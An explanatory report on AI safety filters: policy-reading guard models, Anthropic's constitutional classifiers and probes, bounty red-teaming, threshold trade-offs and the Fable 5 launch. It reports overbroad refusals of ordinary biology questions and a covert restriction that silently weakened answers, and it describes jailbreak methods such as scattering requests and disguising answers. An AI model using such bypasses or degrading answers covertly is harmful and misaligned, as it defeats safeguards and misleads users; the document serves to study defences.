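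OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples. It also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer. The model can work with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but in early tests it did best with 400 to 600, which is less than a page.

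The school's policy might define an exam as any assessment that pupils have not yet sat, and might count stating, confirming or ruling out an answer, in any language, as revealing it. It would allow questions about dates, past papers, practice quizzes and biology in general. A filter that applied this policy correctly would stop all three pupils and allow all twelve legitimate questions if it had access to whole conversations, because a message like "Is it B?" could be about anything when read alone.

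Whoever writes the rules still has to make the hard decisions. Suppose question 4 on an exam asks what a mitochondrion does, and a pupil innocently asks the chatbot the same thing. Two clauses apply, because the chatbot's reply would both teach general biology and state an exam answer. The school has to decide which clause takes precedence, even with a better guard model.

When a teacher discovers the question about Maya's grade, the school can add one sentence to the policy, and the change takes effect immediately. OpenAI suggests first testing a revised policy on sample content to find definitions that are too broad. It often launches its own products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The school could also use its policy to generate training examples for a classifier, which would be cheaper to run but slower to change.

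Each extra policy in the same prompt makes a model somewhat less accurate. In a test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company gave models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of items right. The general model OpenAI built it from got 32.5%, and the much bigger gpt-5-thinking got 43.2%. The scores are low partly because the marking was strict. A filter that was right 90% of the time on each of eight policies, independently, would get all eight right only 43% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, or whether they were new to the models.

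*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses policy documents without requiring a special format. It splits them into passages and retrieves the ones most relevant to the answer under review. One language model argues from those passages that the answer is harmful, and another defends it. After two rounds, a judge model gives the answer two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaking the rules and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe.

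An operator changes the rules by swapping the documents. The debate slows each decision, and Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is only as good as its policy. When they added OpenAI's usage policies to a standard set of safety rules, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 84.0% to 88.7%. OpenAI found that extra policies reduce accuracy, but the two results don't conflict because CourtGuard's models receive only the retrieved passages.

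How well the policy is written also affects a filter's score, and therefore any comparison between such filters. ServiceNow's researchers report in *AprielGuard* that gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so they had to write one before they could test it.

### Tests on unfamiliar policies

Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard on a task far from ordinary safety by replacing its safety rules with Wikipedia's vandalism policy and having it judge 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It got 90% right, as did the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, while the general model behind gpt-oss-safeguard got 86%. CourtGuard's lead over the general model, which they call significant, is four edits and could easily be luck. Wikipedia's rules are also public, so all of these models may well have been trained on them.

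In a second test, CourtGuard judged 33 privacy and copyright cases under European law. A legal expert agreed with it in 31 of them (93.9%). However, the expert was reviewing CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts, and it's easier to agree with an argument you're given than to reach the same conclusion independently.

Hoover and colleagues built a harder test, DynaBench. It has 543 conversations, each with a policy of between 1 and 91 rules, such as a ban on discounts. None of the rules appeared in the data used to train their guard model, DynaGuard. They report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms. DynaGuard scored 73.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 70.1. Two guard models built around fixed categories did far worse. WildGuard scored 20.9, and Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1 even after Hoover and colleagues gave it a custom category for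 policy violations. Both did well on ordinary safety tests, so their weakness was in enforcing custom rules.

A model can seemingly learn to apply new rules by practicing on other rules. Hoover and colleagues started with a small general model that scored 26.7 on DynaBench. Training it on ordinary safety data raised the score only to 33.3, while training it on thousands of unrelated policies raised it to 75.4. Long policies remained difficult, and accuracy fell as the number of rules grew.

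The training and test policies in DynaBench came from the same team, though, and may resemble each other in ways that help DynaGuard. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, provide a check on this. Their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some cases keep the agent's action the same and change only the policy, so that sending a document is allowed in one case and forbidden in the next. A filter that has merely learned what bad behaviour looks like will get one of the two wrong. Feng and colleagues ran several guard models on both test sets, with these accuracies:

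| Guard model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard (4 billion parameters) | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard (8 billion parameters) | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters, fixed categories) | 58.9% | 51.9% |

About half the cases in each set are violations, so random guessing would score around 50%. AdaGuard and DynaGuard each lose at least 16 points on the other team's test. Part of the drop may be because DynaBench consists of chats and AdaptiveSafety mostly of agents' actions. Even so, someone who writes a new policy should expect results closer to the lower figures than to those a developer reports on its own test. Qwen3Guard's accuracy on DynaBench looks passable only because it lets almost everything through, catching about 2% of the violations.

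All of these tests give the filter a written rule and measure how well it can enforce that rule against a new harm, but not whether anybody would have noticed the harm.

### When a literal rule is the better choice

A policy-reading filter is better than a word list for most of what the school wants, but a literal rule does some things better.

Anyone can inspect a word list and see exactly why it blocked a message. A guard model's output can include rule numbers and reasons, which help a reviewer, but OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning may include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard by rewarding correct verdicts, without checking whether its explanations were true. If a pupil's parents complain about a blocked message, the school can be certain of the reason only if a literal rule blocked it.

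Literal rules are also exact. Under one rule in DynaBench, a chatbot must connect a customer to a human once the customer has typed "representative" four times, and not before. Hoover and colleagues list this kind of counting as one of the things that make a policy hard for guard models, but a few lines of ordinary code count correctly every time.

A user's message also cannot change a word list's rule, whereas a guard model may follow instructions in the message. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could get its models to say a phrase that the operator had forbidden. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model withheld the phrase in 51% of the tests, compared with 64% for the general model from which OpenAI built it. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the models behave as filters.

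Literal rules therefore suit prohibitions where what they forbid has a fixed form. The school could print a unique code beside every answer in the key and block any reply that contains a code. No honest question would trigger this rule, and it would catch a chatbot that copied the key verbatim. It would not help when a pupil asks "Is it B?", so the school would still need a filter that can follow a conversation.

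## Training a filter on examples that AI writes from human rules

The school could train a classifier to follow conversations, but it would need thousands of examples, including paraphrased, translated and split-up requests that no pupil has sent yet. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described how Anthropic used language models to write such examples for questions about weapons, based on rules that people wrote.

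### People write the categories and AI fills them in

The paper includes a constitution against chemical weapons. The harmful half lists kinds of help, such as acquiring restricted chemicals or getting around export controls. The harmless half lists topics like high-school chemistry, common medicines and baking. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier should react only to chemical weapons.

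Anthropic turned the constitution into a filter in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to answer questions but not to refuse harmful ones, writes requests in every category. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second language model removes any examples in which the first one refused anyway.
3. Software disguises the examples while keeping their meaning. It translates them, paraphrases them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes.
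4. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and answers, which they collected from contractors and not from users.
5. They train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

Adding the harmless examples generated from the list of allowed topics improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers already had the contractors' ordinary requests to learn from. Harmless examples help because an owner sets the threshold so that the filter blocks only a small share of harmless exchanges. If a classifier gives high scores to both homework and weapons work, the owner has to raise the threshold, and the filter misses more of the weapons work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with downloadable weights that uses the same idea. For each harm, the model's constitution also states which legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism and support for victims.

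More AI-written data doesn't always make a filter better. Anthropic's prototype also learned from attacks that a language model had invented, which helped. The researchers left these attacks out of the training data for a later version because the same process produced examples that were meant to be harmless but were too similar to the harmful ones.

Language models can use this method to produce many new forms of a known harm, but they won't produce examples of a harm missing from the constitution, such as a pupil asking for Maya's grade.

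### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier blocks harmful requests and any attempt to agree on a code with the model, regardless of the coded message's content. The ban on codes is a narrower version of the school's English-only rule, since it blocks messages that the output classifier might not be able to decode.

The output classifier gives a new score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

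Each training example has only one label, for the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict that label from the beginning of the answer. Call its raw score after t tokens z_t. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns a raw score into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes about 95%. During training, the prediction after t tokens is

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × (the highest of σ(z_1), …, σ(z_t))

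The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. By then the prediction is the highest probability so far, which matches how the filter works in use. If the first three probabilities are 10%, 70% and 20% and the threshold is 60%, the filter stops the answer at the second token, regardless of the third probability. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

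A user still sees whatever text appeared before the system stopped the answer. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases a judge model found that the visible part of the answer was already harmful.

### The first results

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They were offered up to $15,000 per report to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. When the researchers required full detail, the best report answered five.

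This was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected to the goal because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple calculation to estimate how much partial answers help an attacker. They assumed that a weapons project needs 50 steps and that each succeeds 95% of the time with an unrestricted model's help. With the filter, they gave the attacker a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. Otherwise the attacker gets half the detail, and the step succeeds half the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 0.95^50, about 8%, to 0.77^50,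 about one in 470,000.

However, this assumes that one failed step ruins the project. If the attacker could notice each failure and retry that step once at the same odds, the chance of finishing would be 88% without the filter and 7% with it. The filter would reduce the attacker's chances by a factor of 13 instead of 36,000. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and acknowledge that people can recover from some errors.

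Anthropic then trained classifiers that need less computing power on the chemical-weapons constitution and expanded its harmless half. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, reports a test with 10,000 AI-generated attacks. The success rate was 86% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

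The 4.4% probably makes the system look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks in their own collection, within limits on false positives. The refusal figure also doesn't reflect large differences between users. A chemist would have been refused much more often than the average user, since the classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

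In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week attacking a system guarded by these classifiers. The 339 participants had to get it to answer eight questions on chemical weapons, and they put in about 3,700 hours and 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and it paid the four $55,000 in total.

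The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants could see immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could repair a real product. Even so, somebody took less than a week to find a universal jailbreak for a filter that had stopped over 95% of a fixed set of attacks.

### Judging the request and the answer together

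Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of attack that beat Anthropic's first system:

- In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text and has the model put them together. The input classifier sees only the pieces.
- In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent words for dangerous substances. The output classifier sees only an innocent answer.

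The first system checked requests and answers separately, so a user could tell the model in the request how to disguise its answer.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then keeps checking the request and the partial answer together as the model writes. This should help against both kinds of attack, because words that seem innocent alone look more suspicious beside the request that gave them another meaning, and a scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts reassembling it. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

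The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

To use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of a large one, much as OpenAI does. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users, because it only passes the exchanges it flags to the large classifier and never blocks one itself.

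The small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the large one, which reads about 10% of the traffic. If running the large classifier on everything would cost 1, then:

- the small classifier costs 1/3 × 100% = 0.333;
- the large classifier costs 1 × 10% = 0.100;
- the cascade costs 0.433, and the small classifier accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that.

This matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The obvious next step was to make the first stage cheaper, because eliminating the second stage's cost would have reduced the total by less than a quarter.

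The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer large classifier and better engineering accounted for a factor of three, so splitting the work contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 estimated above.

A cascade also adds a point of failure, because the large classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the small one passes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collection. The threshold is less certain to catch attacks that differ from those.

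### Probes on the model's activations

The first stage became almost free when Cunningham and colleagues stopped using a separate language model for it. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards after use. An activation probe takes these numbers and calculates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

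Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, and b is 0.5. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 73%. A real probe does the same with many thousands of activations from all the model's layers. Training sets only the weights and the constant.

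Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to this basic method. First, during training they average the raw scores over 16 tokens before converting them to a probability, so that a single odd token doesn't stop an answer. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. Without averaging, the single high score would give over 99.9%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this takes less memory.

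The second change deals with the problem that each label applies to a whole exchange. Imagine two exchanges that begin with the same friendly chat about gardening, after which only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the gardening chat a 50% chance of being harmful, although there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

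w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all tokens)

where z̄_t is the averaged score at token t and τ is a setting, here 1, that controls how strongly high scores dominate. If an exchange had just two tokens, scored −3 and 3, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore treat the gardening chat as harmless at almost no penalty, even when the exchange later turns harmful. In a harmless exchange, any token with a high score gets most of the weight, so training penalises false alarms heavily.

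Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. But a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through an API generally can't add one.

The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, almost matching the large classifier. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

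The two also tended to make different mistakes. Averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers. The final system therefore uses the probe twice. It screens every exchange, and when it sends one to the large classifier, the system combines both raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the whole system uses about 0.055 on the scale above, compared with 0.433 for the cascade of two classifiers. This almost eightfold reduction is in line with the one Cunningham and colleagues report. When Anthropic announced the system in January 2026, it estimated the extra compute at roughly 1%. Anthropic was using the newer system by the time Claude Fable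 5 came out in June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic method that adds a short instruction after each answer to have the model assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model reuses its earlier processing of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be high for blocking users, but the assessments go to human review. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

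### Counting the successful attacks

Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack qualifies if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. The intervals below are 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
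|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

A Poisson interval gives the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced a count. If rare events happen independently and their average number is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k is e^−μ × μ^k/k!. Red-teamers found two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries. If the true average for a campaign of that size were 7.2, the chance of finding two or fewer would be 2.5%. The upper end of the interval is therefore about 7.2 vulnerabilities per 226,000 queries, or 32 per million.

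Anthropic's announcement claims that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The rates in the table differ by that much, but the intervals for the first two systems overlap almost completely. If both systems were equally hard to break and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random in proportion to the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The final system's single vulnerability isn't clear evidence of progress over the first system either, because the same calculation gives a result at least that good about 15% of the time.

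Pooling the three later systems, which all judge the request and the answer together, gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries in total, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Judging the two together probably helps, but these counts don't show how much each later change added.

The intervals are also too narrow, because one person may send thousands of similar queries, which aren't independent tries. Before the last two campaigns, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes may have made participants more effective, in which case the later systems are better than their rates suggest.

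The largest gap in the evidence is that the bounty programme for the cascade measured only how well the filter resisted the people who took part, and more capable attackers did break it. No participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. An earlier conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented the cascade as the production-grade system and claimed that the red-teaming demonstrated "protection against universal jailbreaks". But according to a footnote in the full paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

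Cunningham and colleagues report that 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the final system produced no universal jailbreak, meaning none that got answers to all eight questions. They also cite a looser definition, under which a universal jailbreak consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to at least six of the eight, so it would seem to qualify under that definition.

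Anthropic built these filters, chose the questions, set the pass mark and used language models to grade the answers. However, most of the attackers were outsiders with money at stake, and the paper went through peer review and includes results that a company might have preferred to leave out. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the paper doesn't report how many vulnerabilities each found.

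Anthropic announced that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the increase in the refusal rate that the classifiers caused in the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design on real traffic and found that it refused 0.073%. Compared with that rate, the fall was about a third. The cascade refused 0.036%, so the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade did but uses much less computation.

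### The ability a jailbreak costs

A jailbreak can get past a filter and still be of little use, because the model may reason worse when it has to decode the request and disguise its answer. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, normally and under each of two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer.

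| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% |
| First attack | 32.3% |
| Second attack | 49% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Without an attack, the model scored 49 points above that. The first attack cut this advantage to 7 points, a loss of about 85%, and the second cut it to 24 points, a loss of about half. An attacker who needs many correct answers in a row, as in the 50-step project, would get little help from the model under either attack.

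The large difference between the attacks is worrying for a defender. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably find ways past the filter that preserve more of the model's ability. A few months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported such an attack. It got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, while reducing those models' ability by less than 5%. The test used only 25 prompts, but a developer can no longer assume that an attack that beats the filter will also spoil the answer.

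## Setting the threshold between missed harm and blocked users

The owner of a classifier has to choose the score above which the filter acts. Imagine a classifier whose raw scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and another centred on 4 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so every threshold produces some errors:

| Threshold | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges missed |
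|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% |

The owner can switch between these rows quickly, without retraining anything. Improving both columns at once requires a better classifier, which would move the two curves further apart.

The best row depends on what each error costs. Suppose a miss is K times as bad as a wrong block, and an exchange has probability p of being harmful. Letting it through costs p × K on average, and blocking it costs 1 − p. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

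p > 1/(1 + K)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the owner should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

But p has to be the probability of harm in real traffic, and a classifier's score usually isn't. Suppose developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it scores an exchange at 99%. That score amounts to evidence of 99 to 1 that the exchange is harmful. If only one in 100,000 real exchanges is harmful, the odds before that evidence were 1 to 99,999. Multiplying the two gives odds of 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%. So an exchange scored at 99% may be right at the break-even point.

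### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter detects 90% of the harmful ones. The table compares two false positive rates, both taken from the refusal rates Anthropic quoted when announcing its newer classifiers in January 2026.

| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
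|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.38% | 90 | about 38,000 | 0.24% |

Even with the better filter, about 98 of every 100 blocks are mistakes. Detecting all 100 harmful exchanges would barely help, because it would add only ten correct blocks. For half the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

If the filter refuses outright, it blocks about 56 harmless exchanges at the lower rate, and 422 at the higher rate, for each harmful one it stops. That may be a good trade for preventing help with a biological weapon, but it's a terrible one for preventing mild rudeness.

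Rerouting to a weaker model makes each false positive less harmful, since the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. In the formula above, K goes up, so the owner can set a lower threshold. However, the 90 harmful requests also get an answer, so rerouting only makes sense if the weaker model can't give dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own. A false positive also does more harm than it seems to when someone asks a medical question that only the stronger model would have answered correctly.

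Human review is expensive at these volumes. At five minutes per flagged exchange, the lower rate would occupy about 53 people for eight hours a day, and the higher rate about 400. Unless users wait for a verdict, review comes too late to stop the answer, though it can still lead to a ban. A second classifier can shorten the queue. If it cleared 99% of the 5,000 false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, reviewers would see 81 harmful exchanges and 50 harmless ones. This works only if the second classifier doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

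### Why Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions: Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's apps automatically switched to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API instead blocked the request by default and gave a reason, but developers could opt in to the fallback.

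Anthropic reported early on that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with a rate per exchange. If a session had 20 exchanges and each independently had a 0.25% chance of triggering the safeguards, they would trigger at least once in about 5% of sessions. The average also hides large differences between users, since a biologist might trigger the safeguards in almost every exchange and a novelist might never trigger them.

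Part of this was deliberate. Anthropic made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, and it can also stop some jailbreaks. In the invented classifier above, suppose a typical harmful request scores 4 and a disguise lowers its score to 1.5. The request would get past a threshold of 2 but not one of 1. An attacker with that disguise could still get milder material, and Anthropic said the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind.

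In biology, the margin covered most of the subject. Anthropic's earlier filters blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but the company was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and the model's growing ability to do laboratory science. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Models of this class beat specialised ones, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but less clearly than earlier models did. It also concluded that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on such weapons.

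Intent is also hard to read in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with that work could look much like one for help with a poison. In September, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* relayed a New York Times report about users who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they were trying to make a weapon. The case supports the claim that some users exploit the ambiguity, but Anthropic identified them by a pattern of behaviour, which a wider margin on single requests may not have revealed.

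Anthropic's other stated reason was that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, including for people who had no interest in biology.

### What users and evaluators ran into

The day after launch, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and triggered a downgrade, though the question no longer did so by the time the article appeared. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported similar complaints from customers. More complaints followed in July, when Fable 5 returned after a government order had taken it offline. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) described screenshots of flagged questions about caterpillars and mitochondria. Derya Unutmaz, a doctor, posted that Fable 5 had refused to list the top ten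 unanswered questions in cancer research, and called it "as useless as before". The notice shown to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad".

Screenshots can't show how common a problem is, because nobody posts the questions that went through. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test with no named author, is more useful here. The tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and used Opus 4.8 as a control. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions:

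| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

The tester emphasized that school biology questions were rerouted more often than virology questions. With only 15 questions in each subject, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the gap may mean nothing. Because Anthropic had chosen to reroute most biology, the test also measures the width of that safety margin more than the classifier's mistakes. But a margin that includes all 15 school questions is very wide, and it's hard to see what harm rerouting the giraffe question could prevent.

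Professional evaluators often couldn't tell which model they were testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, recorded about 35%. Both rates are above Anthropic's 5% but don't contradict it, because benchmarks contain more science than ordinary conversations and long tasks give a classifier more chances to trigger. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search for it.

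Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's filter stopped, and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The weaker model thus correctly answered about 38% of all the questions, which is good evidence that users lose much less from rerouting than from refusals. Rerouting may still have lowered performance on longer work. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may have been harder.

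In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, a study of the launch version of Fable 5, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) pointed out that audits of medical AI check for unsafe answers but not for harmless questions that go unanswered. A developer that hears mainly about unsafe answers will tend to set its threshold too low and block too many harmless questions.

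Anthropic's argument about timing is fairly strong, because if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, a biologist would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway, which is what the fallback provided. The argument is weaker for someone who paid for Fable 5 and whose work stopped halfway with an error. It also justifies a wide margin only for as long as Anthropic needs to build a narrower one.

### A restriction that users couldn't see

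Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The system deliberately made Fable 5's answers to these requests less useful without telling the user, rather than handing the requests to another model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 3,000 weakened answers daily.

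Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rivals who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The policy angered many people, including some who usually side with the company on safety. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model instead, and users see a notice.

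Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation for hiding its filter. Users can probe a visible filter and learn from each block which wording failed, so it has to be robust. A hidden filter gives attackers less to learn from, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and block fewer harmless requests. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives after the switch to a visible filter.

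Hiding a filter may reduce the number of false positives, but it makes each one worse. Users who don't know an answer was weakened may rely on it, whereas a visible refusal would let them rephrase the question or go elsewhere. The developer also loses the complaints that would reveal its mistakes, and outsiders can't check its claim that false positives are rare. Anthropic later called secrecy "the wrong tradeoff". Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of restriction.

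### Rewriting the biology constitution

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised constitution. In Anthropic's published method, language models write most of this data, including both harmful and harmless examples.

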